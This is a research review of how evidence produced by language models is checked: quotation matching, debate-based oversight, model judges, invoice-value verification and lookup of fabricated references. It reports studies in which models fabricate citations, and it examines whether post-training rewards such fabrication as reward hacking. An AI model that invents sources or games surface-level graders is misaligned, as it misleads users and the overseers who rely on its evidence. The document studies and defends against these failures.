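# Checking the evidence language models produce: verification after generation compared with prompt-level and model-level guardrails

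## What counts as evidence, and where it can be checked

A large language model generates text in small fragments, choosing each one using probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. People use these models to summarise company reports, answer medical questions and review software, and they often want evidence for the answers. Evidence here means anything the model supplies to support a claim, such as a quotation, a reference, a figure, a log or a test result. Some of it is false, because the model generates the evidence by the same process as the claim, and nothing in that process ensures that a quoted sentence appears in the document or that a reported test ran.

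How far a record can be trusted depends partly on who made it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on tracing the behaviour of agents, which are language models that call tools and act in several steps. Wang and colleagues sort records by origin. Some come from the software that runs the agent and logs each tool call as it happens, while others are the agent's own reports, including generated citations. They rank self-reports as the weakest kind, because a citation may not support the sentence it accompanies. In this report, attested evidence means evidence that a trusted tool or environment recorded. For example, a test runner's log is attested, but the words "all tests pass" in the agent's closing message are only an assertion. (Wang and colleagues reserve "attested" for logs protected against later tampering, and found little reporting of such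 protection.) Even a good log shows that a step took place, but a person or a model still has to judge whether the result justifies a conclusion.

### One claim and three safeguards

In an invented example, an analyst loads a company's annual report into an assistant and asks how the year went. Software finds passages that look relevant and adds them to the model's input, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. The model generates the answer "Revenue rose 23%, see page 4." Page 4 does contain the 23% figure, but it covers only the services division. The whole company's revenue rose 9%.

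A prompt-level guardrail is an instruction given to the model before it writes anything, for example to state only figures that appear in the report and to give the page. Such instructions help considerably. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen models 222 synthetic clinical questions, four medical guidelines as sources, and an instruction to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. Eleven of the fourteen did so for more than 90% of their claims. The smaller claude-haiku-4.5 did so for only 56.5%, and the prompt could not prevent the rest, because, as the paper puts it, "an instruction is not a guarantee". The analyst's case has a different weakness, since the model there did follow the instruction. The 23% figure is in the report, on page 4.

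A model-level guardrail sits in trained weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. One way to build one is to train the generating model itself to produce fewer invented figures. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) calls such safeguards "embedded" and notes that users cannot easily change them once the model is running, and that building each one takes a large set of human ratings.

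The other way is to screen the model's inputs and outputs with a separate trained classifier. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, built one at Meta by fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter language model on examples from a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. The classifier receives a numbered list of hazards, the conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the assistant's. It returns "safe" or "unsafe", with the codes of any hazards it detects. On responses from the team's own test set, its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.953, where 1 is perfect. On ToxicChat, a public benchmark with a different policy, it scored 0.626, still higher than the moderation tools the team compared it with.

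The model card for a later version, Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, lists fourteen hazard categories. Falsehood is part of the definition of two, defamation and wrong information about how elections work. A mistaken revenue figure belongs to neither, so the classifier would correctly label the analyst's answer safe under its own categories. An operator can add categories in the prompt, but a category for false figures is of little use to a classifier that isn't given page 4. Inan and colleagues also warn of wrong judgments on matters outside the training data.

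Post-hoc verification happens after a sentence is generated and before anyone relies on it. A component other than the one that produced the sentence does the checking. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) defines the verdict as binding on the system rather than advisory. In the analyst's case, a short program might open page 4, search for "23%" and find it, so the claim would pass. The program would have rejected a wrong page number or an invented percentage, but it cannot detect that the figure belongs to one division.

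### A check that is itself a model

NeMo Guardrails, the open-source toolkit that Rebedea and colleagues introduced, sits between the user and the model and lets developers attach "rails". NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* distinguishes rails for user input, retrieved passages, the course of the dialogue, tool calls and model output. Only the output rails could stop the sentence about revenue, because it does not exist until the model has answered.

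The toolkit's fact-checking rail is an output rail that uses a language model to check answers. The model's prompt contains the retrieved passages as evidence, the answer as a hypothesis, and a yes-or-no question about whether the evidence entails the hypothesis. The software converts the reply into a score between 0 and 1, and the assistant refuses to respond if the score is below 0.5. Developers must turn the check on for the messages they want covered, so they can leave out small talk. If the judging model reaches its output limit before giving a verdict, as models that reason at length sometimes do, the software records a score of 0.0 and blocks the answer.

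This is post-hoc verification in its timing, but it works by instructing a model and so has the usual weakness of instructions. NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking*, the current documentation, describes performance as "strongly dependent on the capability of the LLM to follow the instructions". For models that do not follow them reliably, it recommends purpose-built detectors such as AlignScore and Patronus Lynx, which are also trained models. The only accuracy figure published in the original paper, about 80%, dates from 2023 and comes from testing two models, both of which have long had successors, on a balanced set of grounded and ungrounded answers. One of the two, text-davinci-003, had also written the ungrounded answers, so the test was somewhat artificial even then.

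A language model in this role is called a model judge, and how well it judges seems to depend more on what it is shown than on how capable it is. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example from a corpus in which people had marked the errors. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not settle the question. A judge read that answer alone three times and found no fault each time. When it was also shown the passages, it pointed to the one that gave a price per square foot.

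The measurements support this. On LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark with labelled claims, three judges without the source reached a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of faulty items that the judge flags and the share of sound items that it leaves alone, so 0.5 is chance. With the source, the same three judges reached 0.775 to 0.795. Their prices differed by a factor of ten or more, yet the best judge without the source scored far below the worst judge with it. Kumar and colleagues also had a system revise its work using reports from a judge that could not see the task's instructions. The share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%, whereas simply asking the system to revise raised it to 87%. They report that most of the numerical predictions they had committed to beforehand failed, so the measurements deserve more trust than the theory behind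 those predictions.

A judge given page 4 may well notice the word "services", but it is still a language model, and language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this overlap is larger among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a judge from the GPT family may give high marks to flawed clinical text from that family because neither model can recognise the error. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a judge can also give the same text different scores on different runs. Judges can still be useful, but their verdicts need to come with an error rate measured against human readers.

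### Four questions a check may answer

"We verify the citations" can mean at least four things.

- *Existence*: is there such an item? The report has a page 4.
- *Exactness*: does the answer reproduce the item correctly? The figure on the page is 23%.
- *Support*: does the item, if genuine, give good reason to accept the claim? A figure for one division gives no good reason to accept a claim about the company.
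- *Truth*: is the claim correct? Company revenue rose 9%, so it is not.

A source can easily give full support to a false claim. This would have happened if page 4 had given 23% for the whole company and the company had later restated its accounts. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where a guideline may be out of date. They add that a claim may be correct even if the quotation beside it does not establish it.

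Their study checked, in turn, whether each claim had a citation, whether the quotation appeared in the cited section, and whether the quotation supported the whole claim. A program compared the quotations with the text, and a model judged whether they supported the claims. For claude-opus-5, 98.0% of claims had a citation and the same 98.0% had a genuine quotation, but only 37.1% had quotations that supported every detail. One answer recommended low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation", but the quotation gave the dose and the reason but no starting date. In most such cases, the guideline did contain the missing support. When a model searched the sections that claude-opus-5 had read, the share of supported claims rose to 85.1%, so the problem was largely the choice of quotation. When only the quotations supplied with the answers counted, the best of the fourteen models, gpt-5-mini,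 reached 78.3%.

The 37.1% figure depends on a judge's verdicts. To check the judge, two people labelled 70 cases without seeing those verdicts. The judge's agreement with them was 0.858 and 0.810 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the two people agreed with each other at 0.853. That agreement is good, but both people were authors of the study and 70 cases is a small sample. Two other judges agreed with the first at 0.788 and 0.647, which suggests that the exact percentage would change with the choice of judge.

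Existence and exactness suit a deterministic check, meaning ordinary program logic that gives the same verdict on the same input, because a program can look up a record or compare two strings of characters. Support depends on meaning, so comparing characters can't establish it. For example, the comparison can't show that a heading three lines above the figure restricts it to one division. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, illustrates this limit. A program can search the judgment for each legal reference that the model extracted, but for passages of free text the paper describes essentially one option, a second model, which might also hallucinate.

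Truth is even harder to check, because the document may be wrong and the program has nothing else to check against. The exceptions are claims about something a program can carry out. If the claim is that a column adds up to 410, or that a piece of software passes its tests, the program can do the addition or run the tests, which establishes much more than exactness.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls compilers and test suites the gold standard because eloquence cannot change their verdict. That is true, and its advice to use a deterministic check wherever one exists is sound, but a deterministic check can be wrong every time. The search for "23%" on page 4 will accept the analyst's false claim on every run. If the report printed "23 per cent", the same search would always reject a true claim. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), automatic verification of references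 agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample. It could not distinguish references that do not exist from those missing from its databases, and it could not assess whether a reference supported the claim it was cited for.

### What gets through and what gets lost

Every check makes two kinds of error. It can pass a false or unsupported item (a false acceptance) or block a true and supported one (a false rejection). A system can also abstain, explicitly declining to answer because the required evidence is missing. The fact-checking rail abstains when a check fails. Abstention is usually the safer failure, but it can still be an error, as it was in the answer about the second floor, where the evidence was present.

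In an invented example, a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. A check catches 80% of the false claims but also blocks 5% of the true ones, so 20 false and 855 true claims reach the reader, and 45 true claims are lost. Without the check, an instruction in the prompt cuts the false claims from 100 to 60 and blocks nothing. The last row of the table combines the check and the instruction.

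| Safeguard | False claims passed | True claims passed | True claims lost | False share of what passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 0 | 10% |
| Instruction | 60 | 940 | 0 | 6% |
| Check | 20 | 855 | 45 | 2.3% |
| Both | 12 | 893 | 47 | 1.3% |

The invented check has a balanced accuracy of 0.875, higher than any of the three judges of Kumar and colleagues reached on LLM-AggreFact with the source in view. Even so, when it works alone it blocks 125 claims, of which 45, more than a third, are true. With the instruction in place it blocks 95, of which 47, about half, are true. As the model improves, true claims make up a larger share of those blocked, and users will be more tempted to switch the check off. Operators often do not know these rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) observes that many evaluation pipelines treat a judge's verdicts as the truth.

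The last row also depends on the check catching 80% of the errors that remain after the instruction, as it did with the original hundred, but the rate may differ. The check misses 20 of the original false claims. If the 40 errors that the instruction prevents are all ones the check would have caught, those 20 remain and the false share is 2.2%, hardly better than with the check alone. If the 40 include all 20 that the check misses, no false claim gets through.

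How much a second safeguard adds depends on the pairing. Following an instruction to quote exactly with a program that compares quotations probably adds little, because both address misquotation and neither does much to ensure that the source supports the claim. Using two judges in a row may not add much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of automatic grader and found that the two erred in the same places, and that using one to back up the other helped little. To find out what a second safeguard adds, a developer has to measure it on the errors that remain after the first.

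## Matching quotations and extracted values against the source text

The simplest check after generation is a text search, in which a program looks in the source for the words that a model presents as a quotation. It needs no second model and almost no compute. Some of the early evidence on it comes from research into how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

### Verified quotations in debates

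Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had two copies of a language model argue for opposite answers to a question about a science-fiction story. Only the debaters could read the story. The judge saw the question, one right and one wrong answer, and three rounds of argument. In the main tests, each debater wrote sixteen drafts of every argument and another model picked the most persuasive, so the judge also saw a strong case for the wrong answer.

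A judge who can't read the story can't tell a real quotation from an invented one, so the team added a checking program. The debaters' instructions told them to put quotations between tags. The program changed the quotation and the story to lower case, removed the punctuation from both, and searched for the quotation in the story. There were three possible outcomes:

- *Match*: the program labelled the quotation as verified.
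- *No match*: the program labelled it as unverified but left it in the argument.
- *No tags*: the program ignored the passage and left it as it was.

The judge was told to trust only verified quotations, but model judges sometimes believed unverified ones anyway. The search was deterministic, but its effect on the verdict depended on the judge following that instruction, which is the usual weakness of a prompt-level guardrail. A stricter design would delete any quotation that failed the check. The third outcome leaves another gap, because the program checked only the text that a debater had marked.

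The table gives the share of questions that judges answered correctly. Guessing would give 50%.

| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| One expert model, arguing for an assigned answer | 54% | 78% |
| Two expert models in debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | 89% |

The last human figure comes from an earlier study, and Khan and colleagues expected people to do at least that well on the questions selected for their own study. The other human figures come from small samples of questions, 47 in the main test, but that test alone collected 953 judgments.

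These results don't show how much the quotation check contributed. The single expert had the same checking program as the debaters, so the program can't explain the difference between those two rows. In a further experiment, Khan and colleagues gave a model judge arguments alone, quotations alone, or both. Accuracy was lowest with arguments alone and highest with quotations alone. However, removing the quotations also removed the check, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Isolating the check would require showing judges the same quotations with and without the labels. Khan and colleagues argue, very plausibly, that without verification a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right, but the experiment did not measure this.

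Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used the same device at Google DeepMind on three sets of questions about source texts that only the debaters could read. They changed the tag from "quote" to "passage" because models asked for quotes often copied only the characters' dialogue. Three of the four model judges were more accurate after a debate than with the question alone; the exception was Gemma 7B, the weakest. All four did best when they were given the source text, which suggests that verified excerpts are a poor substitute for the source when the judge could read it.

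Kenton and colleagues think the earlier experiment suggests that quotation verification, more than argument, made the judges accurate. The experiment supports this conclusion for quotations but not for verification in general. They also doubt that a quotation checker would realistically help people supervise much more capable systems, whose advantage over those people would go well beyond having read a document. This objection matters less in ordinary document work, where the user usually has the source and wants to know whether the model copied it correctly.

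### A genuine quotation can mislead

In an invented example, a test report reads: "The pump passed the pressure test on 12 May. The laboratory withdrew this result in June because the gauge was faulty." Someone asks a model whether the pump is safe, and the model answers yes and quotes the first sentence. The quotation matches the report exactly, so the program verifies it. But the quotation is not good evidence that the pump is safe, because the next sentence withdraws the result.

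Something similar happened in the study by Khan and colleagues when a single expert argued for the wrong answer. The expert often quoted passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided those that would have refuted it, so every quotation could be genuine even though the answer was wrong. Human judges chose wrongly in 22% of all single-expert sessions, including those in which the expert had the right answer, compared with 12% of debates. In 74% of the wrong judgments with a single expert, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the expert.

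An opponent who has read the report can quote the retraction, which a text search would not do. This probably explains part of debate's advantage, but it works only if the opponent finds the right sentence. In 67% of the wrong judgments after debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly. Poorly chosen quotations were also the main weakness in the clinical answers that Zhang and colleagues studied.

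Displaying the sentences before and after each quotation is an easy partial remedy. It would expose the problem with the pump, but not if the retraction were in an appendix forty pages later.

### A looser match accepts more of everything

Exact matching also rejects correct statements. Suppose the same report says, "The valve closed within two seconds in every trial," and a model writes, "The valve always shut within two seconds." The search will not find the model's sentence in the report, even though it is a fair paraphrase. Rejecting it would be right only if the model had presented it as a quotation rather than a summary.

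The obvious fix is fuzzy matching, which accepts text similar enough to the source. One simple measure of similarity is the share of a sentence's words that also occur in the source sentence. The table shows which of four sentences about the valve pass when the check requires an exact match, a share above 85%, or a share above 70%.

| Sentence in the answer | Correct? | Shared words | Exact | 85% | 70% |
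|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The valve closed within two seconds in every trial. | Yes | 9 of 9 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| In every trial the valve closed within two seconds. | Yes | 9 of 9 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| The valve opened within two seconds in every trial. | No | 8 of 9 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| The valve always shut within two seconds. | Yes | 5 of 7 | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Lowering the threshold to 85% allows one correct sentence to pass, but also a false one. At 70%, all four pass. No threshold can accept the paraphrase and reject the false sentence about the valve opening, because the false sentence shares more words with the source. Better similarity measures make such cases rarer, but changing a single word can always reverse a meaning while leaving most of the text intact.

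Even the light clean-up that Khan and colleagues applied makes matching slightly less strict. Removing punctuation is harmless in a short story, but in a table of drug doses, deleting the decimal point would make "1.5 mg" match "15 mg". A search that ignores word boundaries also finds "5 mg" inside "15 mg". Developers therefore need separate matching rules for prose and numbers.

### Extracted values and the claim of zero hallucination

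Businesses often use models to copy values out of documents, such as the total on an invoice. Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) describe HALO, a system for this kind of work, in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*. They work for FlowX.AI, the company that built HALO, so they have a commercial interest in the result. HALO has six layers: answering from approved documents, limits on what the model can do, verification, abstention, a full log, and continuous monitoring. The verification layer combines a model judge with checks that use no model.

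These model-free checks start by looking for the extracted value in the document. An exact match gives the most confidence, and a fuzzy match gives less. A third check is whether the value appears near an expected label, such as "Total:" or "Amount Due:", because a number can be in the document and still be the wrong one. The program then tests whether the values are consistent with each other. For example, the items on an invoice should add up to the subtotal, and the invoice date should come before the due date.

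In an example from the paper with illustrative weights, a model extracts a total of €1,234.56. The program gives 0.30 for an exact match, 0.40 for a position beside "Total Due:", 0.15 for a valid currency format and 0.15 for a plausible size, so the value scores 1.00. If the model swaps two digits and returns €1,243.56, the value passes only the format and size checks and scores 0.30. By the same weights, a genuine amount from elsewhere on the page would score 0.60.

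Label matching could therefore catch some errors that a plain search misses, including the analyst's 23% from the first section. A figure beside "services revenue" fails if the expected label is "total revenue", but passes if the expected label is just "revenue". Fuzzy matching is a poor tool for amounts. The two totals in the example match in six of their eight character positions, so a lenient threshold could accept the error that the exact search rejects.

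Răduță and colleagues tested a small reimplementation of the commercial product's matching and arithmetic checks, without the label search. They used RAGTruth, a public collection of responses from older models, including GPT-4 and Llama-2, in which people marked statements that contradict the source or have no basis in it. The team used 15,090 examples to set the threshold for flagging a response and tested it on another 2,700, of which 34.9% contained a marked error.

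The full version of the check caught 84.2% of the faulty responses, but only 41.5% of the responses it flagged were faulty. A version that accepted only exact matches caught 86.5%, with 40.5% of its flags correct. Converting these percentages into approximate counts shows how the two versions trade one kind of error for the other:

| Version | Faulty responses passed | Sound responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
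| Exact matches only | 127 | 1,197 |
| Exact and fuzzy matches, plus arithmetic | 149 | 1,118 |

The more permissive version flags about 80 fewer sound responses but misses about 20 more faulty ones. Both versions flag well over half of the sound responses, so either would be very hard to use as a gate.

The paper summarises each version with an F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught and the share of flags that are correct. The full check scored 0.556 and exact matching 0.551. Flagging every response would score about 0.52.

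The check carries some information about which responses are faulty, but Răduță and colleagues are too generous in calling it a strong detector for one of the collection's three tasks, turning structured records into prose. Its F1 score on that task was 0.776, but flagging every response would score about 0.78, because their published figures imply that about 64% of the responses were faulty. A fairer measure is the chance that the check gives a faulty response a worse score than a sound one, which is 50% for a random score. That chance was 66.7% for this task and about 57% for the other two, writing summaries and answering questions.

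Abstention helped to a similar degree. When the system withheld the half of its responses that matched the source least closely, the share of sound responses among those it gave rose from 65.1% to 76.0%. Nearly a quarter of the responses users would still receive contained a marked error.

Model judges did much better than the matching check. Across all three tasks, the matching check ranked a faulty response below a sound one 64.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 84.3% for GPT-5.4-mini. Averaging the matching score with either judge's score slightly lowered the judge's result, to 84.1% and 83.7% respectively, but slightly improved a second measure, average precision. The team concludes that a plain average is the wrong way to combine the two.

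The system does not achieve what the paper's title claims. Răduță and colleagues define zero hallucination as a property of the whole system, in which a false statement can't reach the user "unseen, unflagged, or uncorrected", but they concede in their limitations that some errors will still get through. They tested parts of two of the six layers, and the figures in their insurance case study are illustrative. They also expect the error rate to equal the product of the layers' miss rates. This is correct only if the layers miss errors independently, and they did not measure whether the layers do.

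The experiment is also a somewhat unfair test of the design, because it scored whole prose responses, while the system is mainly meant to check single values against labelled fields. Matching may well work much better for that task, and a test on real invoices would be more informative than the title or the RAGTruth scores.

### Different checks for different claims

Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, divide verification by the type of claim. Their system helps an expert witness write reports on damaged medical devices, and runs on a local computer because the cases are confidential. After the model drafts a chapter, a program extracts dates, identifiers and numbers from both the draft and the source material and compares them by pattern. It holds each item in several formats, so 2024-11-03 matches 03.11.2024. If the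 model writes the identifier BF-1HTJ0 with a letter O in place of the final zero, the program flags it. The program avoids the problem with fuzzy matching because it allows only variations that a developer has judged harmless.

Free text gets a similarity score instead. The program combines several measures, including shared keywords and the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning. By default, it accepts text with a combined score above 45 out of 100 if the measures agree well enough. Sigloch and Benzmüller point out that a plausible false statement can be very close to a true one, which makes statements harder to check than identifiers.

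They tested each component 100 times on material with deliberate errors. The program detected 83% of the false dates, identifiers and numbers, and 72% of the false statements. It also looked for information in the source that the draft had left out, and found 90% of the missing structured items and 65% of the missing statements. Checking for omissions is useful in cases like the pump, where the problem is that the model left out a sentence.

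The comparison itself leaves no room for interpretation, but the program has to recognise an identifier before it can compare it, so the 83% depends on how many formats its patterns cover. The tests included correct statements, but the published results do not include how often the program flagged them, so the detection rates are hard to judge. The expert completed three reports with the system and three without it. Average working time was 30% lower with the system, although the final review took twice as long.

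There is a good argument for using software to check whatever it can, because persuasive wording doesn't affect a text search. Once a search has shown that a supposed quotation is not in the source, also having a model judge it mainly adds another chance of error, as happened when model judges accepted unverified quotations. Averaging the two scores has the same problem, because a high score from the judge can outweigh a failed search.

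Răduță and colleagues suggest letting either check trigger abstention on its own. On RAGTruth, that rule would have blocked at least 64% or so of the sound responses, because the matching check alone flagged that many at the threshold they used. A failed match shows very little about whether a paraphrase or summary is accurate. It should be enough to block a response only where the model was supposed to copy something, such as a quotation or an invoice number. Judging whether "always shut" is a fair account of the valve trials requires reading the source, and the model judges were far more accurate than the text search on that kind of question.

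## Fabricated references: instructions, training and bibliographic lookup

A program can search for a quotation only if it has the source text, but it can often find out whether a cited work exists without that text, because public indexes record most of what scholars publish. Researchers have studied how instructions, training and lookup each affect fabricated references, which makes it possible to compare all three safeguards on one kind of evidence.

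A fabricated reference usually has a plausible title, author names that sound right for the field and a journal that exists. *CheckIfExist* (2026), which presents a lookup tool, describes an analysis of more than 4,000 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The analysis found over 100 invented references in at least 53 papers, all of which had passed peer review.

### Ordinary instructions can make matters worse

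In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) put 144 questions to four models that had no search tools. Each model had to write a paragraph and then a list of references, giving the title, authors, venue, year and DOI (digital object identifier, a permanent code for a publication) for each. They used five versions of the prompt, modelled on demands that real users and companies make. A program then looked up all 17,443 references in two indexes. The table shows the share it could confirm.

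| Version | What the prompt asked for | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5-14B | LLaMA 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | One paragraph, five references | 38.1% | 23.5% | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Year window | The same, all published within a set period | 11.9% | 1.9% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Survey | An overview in three or four categories, eight references | 47.5% | 20.3% | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| Non-disclosure | Baseline, without claiming access to memorised training documents | 34.9% | 17.5% | 7.8% | 4.5% |
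| Combination | All three constraints, eight references | 10.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The year window did more damage than any other single constraint, and combining the constraints generally did even more. Every window ended in 2025 and most were short, so the models had to name recent papers, which probably appeared least in their training data. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, found the same pattern in ten other models. All ten fabricated references more often when asked for recent advances than for influential older work, with differences of 12 to 24 percentage points.

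The models kept to the year window. Of GPT-4o's references, 99.9% had a date inside it, but the lookup could confirm only 1.9% of them. A check for complete fields and in-range years would have passed nearly all of this output. Zhao, Tang and Qian found references whose fields each look right when read separately: real surnames recombined into author lists that no paper has, real journals paired with titles they never published, and close paraphrases of real titles.

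The other two constraints had smaller and less consistent effects. The survey prompt helped Claude Sonnet, perhaps because it could recall enough real papers to fill a broader list, but it hurt both small models. The non-disclosure prompt slightly lowered the share of references that were confirmed. It also led models to leave out DOIs, which made their references harder to look up, so an instruction can weaken both the answer and a later check of it.

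None of the five prompts told the model not to invent references, so this experiment doesn't measure how well such a guardrail works. Naser's prompt did include one: "Only cite papers you are confident exist." But the next sentence asked for at least eight papers, so a model that was confident about only three could not obey both. By Naser's main criterion, the share of references that failed the lookup still ranged from 11.4% to 56.8% across models. Every version of the prompt included the warning, so its effect is unknown.

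Telling models they may abstain has a clearer effect. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, a study by Zain Naboulsi, put 900 questions to twelve models, with and without a line telling them to admit uncertainty rather than guess at a source. The line reduced the share of answers containing any reference from 67.7% to 31.9%, though it helped some models far more than others.

Naser draws the stronger conclusion that models invent references only because users ask for them. The evidence is a control condition in which 3,030 answers contained no references. But the control prompt told the models not to cite anything, so the result shows only that they followed that instruction. In Naboulsi's study, models given only the question included references in about two thirds of their answers, although those questions were about published work.

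### Whether training rewards fake references

Reward hacking means scoring well on the training measure while doing worse at what it is supposed to measure. This could easily happen with references. If training favours answers that look well sourced and nobody checks the sources, an invented reference scores as well as a real one.

Naboulsi registered hypotheses about this in May 2026, before querying any model. The study compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions of the same models after post-training, which turns them into assistants. It used three model families, each with four versions: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, a version trained further on preferences between answers, and the final release. The questions covered US federal case law, academic research and medicine. They were divided equally into questions about well-known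 works, questions about obscure but real works, and questions with no correct reference.

Two of the hypotheses bear most directly on reward hacking:

- *Obscure works*: post-training should raise fabrication most on questions about obscure works, where a good answer would contain a reference but the model probably can't recall it.
- *Requests for references*: asking for references should raise fabrication more in post-trained models than in base models.

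The results did not support the first hypothesis. On questions about obscure works, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated reference rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in the final releases, but it rose about as steeply on questions about well-known works. With twelve models, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, so Naboulsi added three more, which raised the chance to 83%. The effect still did not appear, and the estimate was now slightly in the opposite direction.

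The results supported the second hypothesis much more strongly than the first. When the prompt asked for at least two academic references, the share of post-trained models' answers with a fabricated reference rose from 34.2% to 73.7%. A prompt that asked for a longer answer without mentioning references gave about 45%, so length explains only part of the rise. Some of the rest arises because a single fabricated reference counts against an answer, and answers with more references have more chances to include one. Adjusting for the number of references made the effect much smaller but did not remove it.

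In the three original base models, the same request lowered the share from 9.0% to 0.8% because these models mostly stopped giving references, not because they became more cautious. In a fourth base model, added later, the share rose from 47.8% to 71.7%, as it did in the post-trained models.

Naboulsi also built a grader that used only surface features of the references, such as their number and how plausible the author names looked. It preferred the final release to the base model in 85.8% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of references, this fell to 51.6%, with nearly all pairs tied. A training process that counted references without checking them could therefore encourage fabrication, but the experiment does not show that any developer's process did.

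The study's answer to the question in its title is "possibly, but not proven", which seems right. The evidence fits a simpler explanation at least as well, which is that post-training teaches models to do what users ask, so a model asked for two references will supply two whether or not it can recall any. The timing also counts somewhat against the reward explanation, because most of the change came before any preference training. Compared with the base model, the odds of fabrication were about ten times higher after fine-tuning on example answers and about seventeen times higher after preference training. Separating the two explanations would require training the same model with different rewards.

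### Trained safeguards against fabrication

Naboulsi studied ordinary post-training, which isn't designed to prevent fabrication. Some newer models seem to have learned to decline. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed a reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it without web search. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the team could not find in any of four indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%.

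Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time, and 21.3% of the references it did supply were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always answered and fabricated 13.0% of its references, so it was more reliable when it did answer. Declining is still safer than fabricating a reference, but users can't count on it, because only two of the 26 models declined more than 3% of the time.

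The other model-level option is a separate classifier. Naser trained one on features of the reference text, such as its length, year and number of authors, without database access. Given one real and one fabricated reference from a model excluded from its training data, it would rank them correctly about 83% of the time. Fabricated references tended to have fewer authors, and 5% contained "et al.", compared with 22% of confirmed ones.

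Naboulsi's classifier instead used the internal activity of an eight-billion-parameter model as it produced each reference. It ranked pairs correctly 88.6% of the time on questions it had not seen. A similar classifier trained to separate true from false general statements did no better than chance on references, so this kind of detector may need training on the exact task. Both classifiers were trained on labels that depended on database lookups, so they will have learned some of the lookups' mistakes. They could help decide what to check first, but neither is accurate enough to replace the check.

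### How a lookup works

The program that Zhao, Tang and Qian used is a good example because it is simple and they published its rules. It works in four steps:

1. *Parse*: text patterns split the reference into title, authors, venue, year and DOI. A reference that the program can't split counts as unresolved.
2. *Search*: if there is a DOI, the program looks it up in Crossref, a registry of published works. It also searches for the title in Crossref and in Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, and takes up to five candidates from each.
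3. *Score*: the program compares each candidate with the reference.
4. *Label*: a score of at least 0.85 means "existing", and a score from 0.60 up to 0.85 means "unresolved". Anything lower, or no candidate at all, means "fabricated".

The score is a weighted sum:

score = 0.60 × title + 0.20 × authors + 0.15 × year + 0.05 × venue

Each part runs from 0 to 1. The title part measures how similar the wording is, and the author part measures how many surnames match. The year part is 1 for an exact match, 0.5 if the year is off by one and 0 otherwise. The table applies the formula to five invented references.

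| Reference | Title | Authors | Year | Venue | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper, venue left out | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | Existing |
| Real paper, one of two authors wrong, year off by one | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.825 | Unresolved |
| Real preprint, published two years later in a journal under a new title | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.68 | Unresolved |
| Invented paper, close to a real one by the same authors | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.85 | Existing |
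| Invented paper, real authors, little else in common | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | Fabricated |

The invented paper in the fourth row passes, but the real preprint in the third row fails. A stricter threshold would stop the invented paper but reject more papers that are real. Fuzzy matching of quotations has the same problem, although here the program can at least use several fields together.

Zhao, Tang and Qian checked 100 of the labels by hand. Of the 32 references labelled as existing, 31 did exist, and 29 of the 33 labelled as fabricated were inventions. Of the 35 unresolved references, 16 were inventions, 4 were real works, and the team could not settle the other 15 either. Depending on the model and prompt, between 36% and 61% of references were unresolved, so how they are treated matters a great deal. Passing them would let many inventions through, while blocking them would lose some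 real work, though not much in this sample. It is probably best to hold them for a person to check.

### A threshold can change the result

Naser's lookup searched three indexes and used a similar formula, with 60% of the weight on the title and 20% each on authors and year. References that scored at least 80 out of 100 were labelled "confirmed", and those that scored from 65 to 79 were labelled "probable". The headline hallucination rates include every reference that scored below 80.

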